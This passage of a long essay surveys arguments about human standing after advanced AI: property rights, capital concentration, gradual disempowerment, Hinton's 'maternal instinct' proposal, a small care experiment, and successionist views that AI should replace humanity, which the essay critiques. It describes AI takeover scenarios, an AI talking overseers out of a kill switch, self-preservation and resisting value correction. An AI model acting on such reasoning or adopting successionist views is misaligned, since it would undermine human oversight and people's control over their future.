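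Real retirees have more than legal rights to protect them. They vote, and in many countries do so in greater numbers than the young. Courts enforce their claims against companies and governments, and the judges and police often have retired parents of their own. Above all, workers expect to grow old, so a worker who lets the government seize pensioners' savings weakens a system she is counting on.

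Savings can also become worthless while the law remains in force. Many Germans who had retired on bonds and bank deposits lost nearly everything to inflation in 1923, although nobody confiscated their accounts.

Although an AI can't expect to become an elderly human, it might expect newer systems to overtake it, which would give it a reason much like the worker's to want a rule that protects the less capable. The hope depends on AI systems putting people and outdated AIs under the same rule. They could instead distinguish between the two groups, as Georgia did between its citizens and the Cherokee. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this possibility in *Dos Capital* and notes that, historically, others have often taken the property of rich but powerless groups.

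### If machines did all the work

Hanson's retirees need savings, which many people don't have. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens to ownership after machines can do every job. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

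Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Tools and workers need each other, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when the rich built up more capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from growing without limit. Capital's share of income in developed countries has been between 20 and 40%. If machines can work without people, extra machines no longer raise wages, and capital's share approaches 100%.

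Income would then depend almost entirely on what people owned at the start. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42% own no shares at all. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to making robots. The comparison with shareholders therefore fits only some people.

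Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two people start with the same fortune and earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests 90% of her income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 30 years the first is about eight times as rich as the second, and after a century more than a thousand times as rich. The second can't catch up by working harder, because nobody pays for work.

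Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent this, but they expect it to be hard to collect because investors can move their money to other countries. Suppose capital earns 5% a year and is split equally between two countries, one of which raises its tax. If investors put all their new money into the other country, it will have twice as much capital as the first in around a decade. If returns are 100% a year, this takes a year or less. Governments would have to agree on a common tax, and a country that refused might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined.

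Mowshowitz worries less about inequality as such than about great wealth turning into power. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, and an end to ageing, in a world where other people owned galaxies. He also thinks that such a rich economy could support everyone with a very small tax, if people could still impose one.

Trammell and Patel accept that workers may have won the vote partly because industry needed them. But they argue that groups can also have power because they are able to destroy things, and that this ability could stay widespread after labour has lost its value. They compare that loss to the decline of physical work, which used to keep people fit without their trying. People then had to go to the gym to stay fit, and citizens may similarly have to make a deliberate effort to keep their power once their work is no longer needed.

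They don't say what that replacement would be, and their main example of destructive power is biological weapons. A virus could threaten rich people who own machines, but it would threaten the machines much less. Mowshowitz expects people's share of usable force to shrink to nothing along with their share of capital.

He also questions whether human property would last. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the ones that invest best will end up with nearly everything, even if nobody breaks the law. If they aren't, it will be hard for them to do business. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, compares relying on property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. His comparison assumes that a superintelligence would have as little use for human law as the sea does, which Hanson disputes. Trammell and Patel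 do take human property rights for granted, though, since their calculations begin with human owners whose claims everyone respects.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why states and markets serve ordinary people to the extent that they do. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without people. The paper considers the second reason more important, though it is easy to miss because it has always held.

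The paper's clearest example is the state. Governments have needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who come from the population and can refuse to shoot at it. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and tax revenue and did the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

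This can happen without any AI planning it. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors will otherwise do better, and ministries do so because rival states might gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

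*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if the government responded by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. If it taxed machines instead, it would have less reason to listen, just as people came to depend on it for their income and had to trust it more. Retirees on state pensions already depend on the government in this way, but the government still relies on their children's work.

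### The resource curse and Norway

Some governments already get much of their money without needing their people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Countries with valuable resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but in 2024 nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine argue that this happens because rulers who can sell natural resources gain little by educating their people. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

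The record of the "resource curse" is mixed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

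Norway is the best-known exception. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and the country has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts before companies found the oil. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery, but not those that were already fairly democratic.

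Researchers disagree about how much of this the resources cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. The objection is weaker for the comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource incomes, though they also differ in many other ways.

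The evidence shows that a government which doesn't need its people's taxes may still serve them well, because they can vote it out or because it fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would restrain rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones, so they put their hopes in strong democratic institutions and in keeping human labour central to the economy. A Norwegian government that wanted to ignore its voters would still need human officials and soldiers to cooperate. With enough AI, it might not need them, and no oil state has been in that position.

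The same reader finds it implausible that AI could learn to do every job without being dangerous itself. If the reader is right, people could lose control to the AI before their rulers began to neglect them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the opposite complaint, that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, perhaps long before it arrives, and thinks the resulting conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

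Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and that AI policing could stop protests before they had any effect. Both answers describe a late stage, when AI has already taken over much of the economy and the state. Before then, strikes would still work where employers needed their staff. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also describes AI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions, but treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention.

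## Babies and their mothers

A newborn baby has nothing to trade and cannot vote or threaten anyone, so it lacks the protections that fur hunters, pensioners and citizens have relied on. It usually does well anyway, because someone far more capable wants it to. Geoffrey Hinton thinks people will be in the baby's position relative to superintelligence, and that their safety will have to come from the superintelligence wanting them to do well.

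### Hinton's argument

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because machines much smarter than us would find "all sorts of ways to get around that" (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He expects any intelligent agent to try to stay in existence and gain more control, even if nobody gave it those goals. He concluded, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

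He gave a fuller version that December, in an interview that Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, prints at length. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI much more intelligent than people could take control if it wanted to. A kill switch wouldn't help, because the AI could talk the person in charge of it out of using it.
2. People therefore have to make sure that it doesn't want to.
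3. Hinton knows of only one case in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one, which is a baby and its mother. Evolution gave her instincts that make this possible.
4. Developers could build AI that similarly cares more about people than about itself.
5. Such an AI could rewrite its own code, but it wouldn't remove its care for people, because it would know that they would suffer.

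Hinton hoped that if one AI turned against people anyway, the other "AI mothers" would restrain it. He had held this view for only a few months, and said of the future in general that "we're all just making guesses".

He has since repeated the analogy. At the DiscoveryX conference in Toronto in 2026, he urged companies to stop thinking of AI as an executive assistant. According to BetaKit, one of his slides said that AI with a maternal instinct would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". In Tenerife that October, he said that a mother might want to sleep when her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up.

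Hinton also compares AI to a tiger cub. He told CBS News in April 2025 that the cub is cute now, but you should worry unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up. The newspaper ABC Color reported that he used both this comparison and the mother and baby one in Tenerife. He said that AI offers too many benefits for people to get rid of the tiger, so they should try to move to the relationship of mother and baby.

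Hinton uses the tiger cub to warn about what could happen and the mother to propose what to build. A keeper can feed a tiger by hand for years without removing the instincts that make it dangerous. Developers have more influence over an AI system's inclinations, so Hinton can hope for an AI that relates to us as a mother does to her baby. Matthew Barnett's objection to the chimpanzee analogy also applies to using the tiger analogy as a forecast, because the tiger analogy shows only what could happen.

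A baby can influence its mother but hardly controls her. Its crying can get her out of bed, but she decides what is wrong and what to do about it, and the crying works only because she already cares. Since a baby makes almost no decisions even though its interests count for a great deal, people in the same position relative to advanced AI could be safe and still have very little political status.

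### Why mothers care

Biologists explain why natural selection favoured maternal care largely through a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that leads an animal to help a relative tends to spread if

rB > C

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when rB is greater than C. B is the number of extra offspring the relative can expect because of the help, and C is the number the helper can expect to lose. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a given gene, which is one half for a mother and child. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother who guards her child raises its expected number of offspring by 0.6 and lowers her own expected number of future offspring by 0.2. Then rB is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so selection favours guarding. For an unrelated child, r is about zero, so the rule doesn't favour any sacrifice.

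People and AI systems share no genes inherited from a common ancestor. If anything like Hamilton's rule applied to AI, it would favour care between copies of the same model, which are at least as alike as identical twins. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly argues that kin selection would bias AI systems against us. The paper states Hamilton's rule backwards, but its argument doesn't depend on that mistake.

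Even a mother and her child have different interests. Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of milk benefits a baby by 3 units and harms a future sibling by 4. Selection favours a mother who stops nursing, because the harm exceeds the benefit. But the sibling's loss counts only half as much for the baby's genes, so selection favours a baby that demands more.

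Mothers of many species abandon or kill some of their young when conditions are harsh. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, poor parents left large numbers of babies at foundling hospitals, where many died. Maternal care is usually strong but conditional, whereas Hinton suggests it is unconditional.

An AI mother would also have about eight billion children who disagree with one another. Hinton raises this problem with the usual aim of aligning AI with human values, which he compares to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. But it applies to his proposal of an AI mother too, since an AI that cared about everyone on both sides of a war would still have to decide whether to stop the war, and on whose terms.

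Hormones such as oxytocin and prolactin help make a mother responsive to her baby, but care can also develop without pregnancy or kinship. Virgin female rats usually avoid or ignore pups, yet many start looking after them after about a week together. People adopt children and love them as their own. Human care "extends well beyond kin", the psychologist Gopnik writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*. This supports Hinton's analogy by showing that an existing capacity for care can extend to unrelated individuals. But that capacity evolved in animals that had young to raise, and AI has no such history.

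The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. But an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle, and a machine might likewise protect people reliably by means unlike a mother's. The objection does show that engineers will have to find those means rather than simply copy hers.

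Hinton also mentions social pressure, in a remark quoted in Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI*. Relatives and neighbours may notice if a mother neglects her baby, and a court can take the baby away. They can do this because they are about as capable as she is. Only other AI systems could put similar pressure on a superintelligence, and they would do so for our sake only if most of them already cared about us.

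Mothers show that a creature can care for a much less capable one and make great sacrifices for it. They don't show how to produce such care in a machine, or how likely anyone is to succeed. Hinton said in Toronto that he "optimistically" puts the risk of human extinction from AI below 15%, but he couldn't have derived that estimate from the analogy with mothers and babies.

### Trying to build care

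When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tries it in a tiny simulated world. People sometimes get thirsty, and a program has two steps to bring them water, which may be poisoned. The program also earns rewards for a separate task, so helping can reduce its reward. A "mother" program blocks its harmful choices and carries out the right ones instead, until Balogh removes the mother program.

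Balogh first proves that if a program's goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, changing the labels for harm won't change the behaviour it learns. Care therefore has to come from outside the program's own goal. Balogh adds it through a fixed list of harms, a learned score for how acceptable each action is, and a veto on actions that score too low. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the program could do its own task without hurting anyone at that moment, but it would then be too late to help safely. The veto therefore allows it only to replace the water.

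In one experiment, programs with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the experiment doesn't test Hinton's fifth step, because Balogh has no general result on whether a program would choose to keep caring. The veto works as long as nothing can tamper with it. A large enough reward for the program's own task overrides a weaker arrangement Balogh considers, which only scales down the value of harmful actions.

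The fifth step is reasonable within limits. If someone offered a mother a pill that would make her indifferent to her baby, she would judge the offer by what she cares about now, and refuse. But an AI that mistakenly cared about our comfort and nothing else would not want to be corrected, for the same reason. An AI could also lose its care without choosing to, for instance if developers retrained it badly. At Ai4, Hinton said only that "most of them" would want to keep the instinct.

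Rewarding an AI for caring behaviour may not make it care. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began forcing him to drink water so she could earn more. Newer training methods avoid some of this problem by having a system work out a person's goals from their behaviour and adopt them as its own. Christian sees this as part of what carers do, but carers must also help in ways nobody has asked for, and sometimes refuse what someone wants.

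People might also favour caring AI by choosing which systems to repair. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection could favour aligned AI if people preferentially restored aligned systems after failures. This effect would last only while AI depended on people for repairs, so it has the same limit as Samuel Butler's argument about horses.

### Guardrails and dignity

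Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". LeCun would "hardwire" AI systems so that they could act only to complete objectives people gave them, within guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He compares these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals. According to illuminem, the two main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, alongside simpler ones such as not running people over.

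The two proposals are further apart than LeCun suggests, because Hinton expects submission to fail. LeCun could answer that a system built to pursue only our objectives would have no reason to try to get around its guardrails. His proposal would then depend on whether engineers can specify the guardrails properly. A rule against running people over is fairly easy to state, but empathy is about as hard to specify as maternal care.

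Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, rejected the comparison at the same conference. She called it "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that "preserves human dignity and agency", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. Her objection concerns what is good for people, so evidence that mothers protect their babies doesn't refute it. Hinton could reply that he would gladly let people stay in charge if he thought they could. Li has emphasised people's shared responsibility for how AI develops, but that doesn't explain how people would keep their agency beside a superintelligence.

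Boran calls Hinton's image sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Fathers also look after babies, so Hinton could say "parent" and keep his argument. Changing the word would not address her other complaint, that he offers a picture of a selfless machine when the few companies building these systems need governance and accountability.

### A child who never grows up

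Good parents prepare their children to manage without them. Gopnik describes parenthood as turning a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. She was writing about how people might bring up AI, but the same standard applies to an AI that looks after people.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) starts from Stuart Russell's worry that people who leave their work to AI will forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they could also lose the ability to care about things, because people keep that ability only by practising it. If AI writes someone's letters, settles her arguments and always picks the best option for her, she gets little practice. A better system would help her put a vague worry into words, then leave her to decide what to do about it.

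An AI that advises people but doesn't decide for them would be a guide, not a guardian. Parents begin as guardians and can gradually become guides because a baby grows up to be its mother's equal. While the baby is small, its mother decides on behalf of a future adult, who will be able to judge her decisions and may one day have to look after her.

Unlike babies, people might never catch up with a superintelligence, and the gap could keep growing. A mother hands decisions over to her child as it grows, but people are already adults, and an AI mother could begin by taking over decisions they now make for themselves.

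A ward who never comes of age is a closer analogy in one respect, because the gap in ability is permanent. Hinton touches on this when he says that a mother whose disabled child will never be as smart as she is still wants the child to do as well as it can. Some adults need others to make decisions for them all their lives, and the law limits how those decisions are made. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone can't decide for herself, and anyone who decides for her must consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

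Human guardians answer to courts. Under a California court's orders, the singer Britney Spears's father and others controlled her money and many of her personal decisions from 2008 to 2021, although she kept recording and performing for much of that time. She got out of the arrangement by going to a judge. A ward of a superintelligence would also need someone to appeal to who had enough power to overrule the guardian.

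The comparison with a ward also fails because most adults could still understand and weigh the decisions in their own lives after superintelligence arrived. Courts look at that ability when deciding whether to appoint a guardian, and they don't appoint one just because someone cleverer is available. Similarly, a patient who knows far less than her doctor can still refuse an operation.

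## Ancestors and builders

Hinton compares people to a baby. An older comparison makes them the parents and AI the child that outgrows them. This presents people as AI's predecessors instead of its inferiors, and it can make even their replacement by AI sound like an ordinary family event.

### Mind children

Roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave the comparison its name. He summarized his reasoning in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his next book. He considered intelligent robots inevitable, barring a cataclysm. He expected them to take over people's essential roles and thought they might then quickly displace people from existence. This alarmed him less than it did others because he saw the robots as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

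That next book, *Robot* (1999), describes machines that will learn our skills and "share our goals and values". In the synopsis Moravec is more guarded. He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement, but only by creating "tame" superintelligences and inducing them to support us for a while, which would take planning and constant upkeep. He expected the future to belong to "wild" ones that people couldn't constrain. So although Moravec called robots our children, he didn't expect kinship alone to make them look after us.

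### Hanson's wider family

People and AI share no genes, but the economist Robin Hanson argues that DNA is only one form of inheritance. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" for anything that shapes the behaviour of a person and her descendants. He says that most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law, and the systems will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. Hanson therefore considers AIs our literal descendants.

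Hanson's definition, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, comes from the general theory of natural selection. A descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing helped to cause and that resembles it, including in its tendency to cause more such things. The definition is so broad that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, they are your descendants too. Hanson thinks they are poor ones, since they share few of your features and soon stop rolling. The descendants most worth indulging inherit a lot from you, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI to do well by these standards.

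Hanson says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, however strange. He therefore thinks people who fear AI as an alien invader are following the wrong instinct. He imagines someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because settlers in space would one day outnumber those who stayed and might even kill them. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, because no one has left yet, so future settlers and future people on Earth would equally be our descendants.

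Calling AIs descendants doesn't show that anyone should care about them. Natural selection also favours men who father as many children as possible, yet few of us think that men who don't are making a moral mistake. One of Hanson's readers made the similar point that widening a word's meaning to include AI doesn't make us feel affection for it. The comparison with space settlers also has a weakness, because settlers leave, whereas AI would stay here and use the same land and electricity, probably within the lifetimes of people already alive. One of Hanson's own standards is that a worthy descendant does little harm to other descendants, and an AI that pushed aside people's children and grandchildren would fail it.

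### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. He told Patel that succession, the replacement of people by AI as the main shapers of the future, is inevitable, for these reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
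3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the argument has gaps. Governments that agree about very little have still restricted nuclear weapons, so the lack of a common plan doesn't show that they can't restrict AI. The fourth step depends partly on the first, because people who could agree on limits might restrict what an AI may own and control. Sutton's conclusion covers succession to "augmented humans" as well as to AI, so his forecast would count as correct even if people with implants still ran everything.

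Sutton encouraged people to feel good about succession, which he called the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror. Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. Sutton answered that most people have little control over the world anyway, and that it is in a "pretty bad" state, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that Russians who were unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

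Sutton added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. If succession will happen whatever anyone wants, most people will never have a chance to refuse it, so this condition is much stricter than it may seem.

### The boot loader

Another comparison places humans before AI but doesn't cast them as its parents. In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped we were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appears that we are. Arena's *The Silicon Man* explains that a boot loader is a small program that runs when someone switches on a computer. It prepares the machine for the main program and then has nothing more to do.

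A boot loader passes on nothing of its character to the operating system it starts, so comparing humans to one implies that AI would succeed us without inheriting our character. The comparison leaves open what happens to people afterwards. A boot loader usually stays on the machine because the computer needs it at the next start, but an AI that could restart itself would not have that reason to keep us.

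Arena offers a hopeful reading in which humanity might find its purpose in creating greater minds, much as immigrants who landed at Ellis Island gave up a great deal so that their children could have better lives. The essay compares this purpose to that of a finch's beak, which is for cracking nuts although nobody designed it. But finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped their ancestors survive, whereas building superintelligence never helped ours, so it can't be our purpose in that sense. A purpose can also be unwelcome. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the essay cites, imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food, and knowing that purpose would not comfort them.

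### Inheritance, forecast and approval

These writers make up to three separate claims:

| | Will AI inherit human culture? | Will AI replace people? | Would that be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | Not soon, he wrote in 2023 | Yes, since AIs are descendants |
| Sutton | Less and less | Inevitably, unless augmented people do | Yes, if the change is voluntary |
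| Musk | Doesn't say | Increasingly likely | He hoped to avoid it |

Sutton's answer about culture comes from his views on how AI will learn. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he predicts that AI will move from learning from human data to learning from its own experience. He has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If Oak Lab succeeds, Hanson's reason for calling AIs our heirs will apply less to its agents than to today's chatbots. Sutton welcomes such agents anyway, so his approval can't rest on their having our culture.

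The claim about inheritance supports neither of the others. An AI could know all of Shakespeare without controlling a single power station, or it could learn everything from experience and still take over the world. Inheriting a culture doesn't make a takeover acceptable either, since the Nazis had inherited Goethe and Beethoven. Human writing contains arguments both for and against slavery, and an AI can learn both. It can also learn what people value without valuing it, just as an anthropologist can study a religion for years and remain an atheist.

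Even so, some people rely on inheritance alone. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher at a major AI company who didn't mind if humans died out. The researcher reasoned that the human spirit would survive in AIs because developers had trained them on human text. The same reasoning implies that the human spirit would survive in a library that nobody was left to read.

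The forecast isn't a reason to approve of the outcome either. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. He may be wrong that there is no alternative, but he kept his forecast separate from his judgement of the outcome.

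### Heirs who don't wait

Parents usually grow old and die before their children inherit, but AI could displace people in the middle of their lives. Shakespeare's King Lear makes two of his daughters rulers while he is still alive, and keeps only the title of king and a hundred knights. The daughters soon tell him to cut the knights to fifty, then to twenty-five, and then ask why he needs even one. Lear can't hold them to the agreement because he has already given away everything he could have bargained with.

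This objection is weaker against a slow succession in which nobody is killed or robbed and people freely choose to have fewer children. Nobody would be pushed aside, though people might still regret that humanity was ending.

A different objection concerns consciousness. At the New York symposium where the Vox reporter Sigal Samuel met the researcher, the organiser Dan Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? But if the AI weren't conscious, the flame would go out, and there might be a great deal of clever activity afterwards with nobody there to enjoy it. Nobody currently knows how to tell whether an AI would be conscious, and the mistake of handing the flame to one that wasn't would be permanent.

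Even if the AIs were conscious and happy, Faggella would still need to show that creating new happy beings can justify ending the lives of existing ones. Most people reject this within a family, where parents may not kill their child to have two happier ones. In Vox, Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to people who claim to judge from the standpoint of the cosmos, but it doesn't show that conscious AIs would have no value, since they would presumably be valuable to themselves too. Whether they would count for more than people is a question about degrees of moral status.

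The comparison with ancestors fits succession by separate AIs better than it fits plans to become posthuman. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who want "posthumans" to replace our species reject succession by separate AIs. They hope to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Someone who expects to live on in a new form isn't really an ancestor, because she expects to be one of the successors. Torres opposes this kind of replacement too, and thinks the label "AI successionism" hides how common support for it is.

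### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why successionist ideas catch on, leaving aside whether they are true. He treats ideas as things that vary, compete and spread, much as genes do. He thinks an idea can spread because it relieves an uncomfortable conflict between a person's other beliefs.

AI produces several of these conflicts. The people who build it usually know the arguments that it might be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others dread extinction, or feel sad that machines may outdo everything people are proud of. Most of us have learned that technology generally makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI. If people see AI as our rightful heir, all this discomfort disappears, because in that story the builders are heroes on the right side of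 history and the future will be good. Kulveit lists "AIs as our children" among the older ideas that people can combine into such a story, along with contempt for humanity, appeals to inevitability and admiration for the strong.

Kulveit's account predicts that the pull will be strongest among people close to AI development. Vox found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, but this is weak evidence, because a meeting on this subject would attract interested people from the laboratories whether or not they felt torn. The account also doesn't explain Moravec well, since he reached his view in the 1980s, when a builder of robots had far less to feel guilty about. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, not who thought of it first.

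A successionist could apply the same explanation to their opponents, because it is also comforting to believe that humanity deserves to keep control, and people who defend humanity can see themselves as heroes too. An idea can be both comforting and true, so *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives readers a reason to check successionist arguments carefully, but no reason to think they are false. Kulveit does think they are false and dangerous, and he gives his reasons in an appendix.

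### Keeping the future human

Kulveit's best argument there is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever succession happens by default will be good. He adds that people could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making any such choice. Most people also want their own children to inherit the future, so successionists could probably bring succession about only by force or trickery.

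Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, turns this attitude into a policy. He wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, which he calls a "replacement species". Governments would limit the computing power available to AI and make developers strictly liable for harm. Companies could still build powerful AI tools for medicine or research. Aguirre thinks such limits are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips AI needs. He doesn't rule out a handover forever, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide on it deliberately.

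Sutton finds this sort of attitude presumptuous. He told Patel that people should avoid feeling entitled to the future because they were here first, and that trying to control it leads to conflict because people want different futures. In a 2023 talk, he also said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong and that some might be more like citizens than tools, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Hanson complains that people who demand "aligned" AI mean AI that is enslaved or mind-controlled forever.

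These replies are stronger objections to a permanent ban, or to building AIs with minds of their own and then confining them, than to not building them yet. Declining to create an AI doesn't enslave it. People can also reverse a decision to wait, whereas a handover is probably permanent. But during a delay, some people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Aguirre expects AI tools to provide much of the same benefit, and if he is wrong, the case for delay is weaker.

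Sutton and Aguirre agree that a change of this size should require people's consent. Sutton has not explained who would have to consent, or what would happen if they said no.

### Do makers own what they make?

If people build advanced AI, they might hope that it will owe them something for making it. John Locke's theory of property offers the simplest version of this claim. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people own their labour and so come to own the things they mix it with, at least where they leave enough for others. He also held that human beings belong to God because God made them.

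Locke did not think that parents own their children, though. Robert Filmer had defended absolute monarchy partly by arguing that fathers rule the children they beget. Locke answered that a father doesn't make a child as a craftsman makes a clock, because he doesn't know how to form the child's parts and usually isn't thinking about making a child.

AI developers fall somewhere between the clockmaker and the father. Sutton describes AI as designed intelligence that we understand. Aguirre describes present systems as "inscrutable numbers" that training adjusts until they work, and suggests that "grown" may be a better word than "crafted". If he is right, Locke's reason for denying that fathers own their children also counts to some extent against developers owning AI systems.

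It is also unclear whose labour counts. Engineers wrote the training programs, factory workers made the chips, and millions of people wrote the text. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea, or has merely wasted the juice. Similarly, we can ask whether a woman whose recipes were in an AI's training data has any claim to the AI.

If an AI has no moral status, ordinary law determines who owns it, and the owner will usually be a company. Any claim other people have is then against the company's owners. If the AI has the moral status of a person, nobody can own it, including its makers.

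### What do the made owe their makers?

Locke argued that parents have temporary authority, which they hold for the child's good and lose when the child can reason for itself. He thought grown children still owed their parents respect and support, roughly in proportion to the care and expense of their upbringing. The philosopher Jane English disagreed, arguing in "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979) that they owe their parents nothing.

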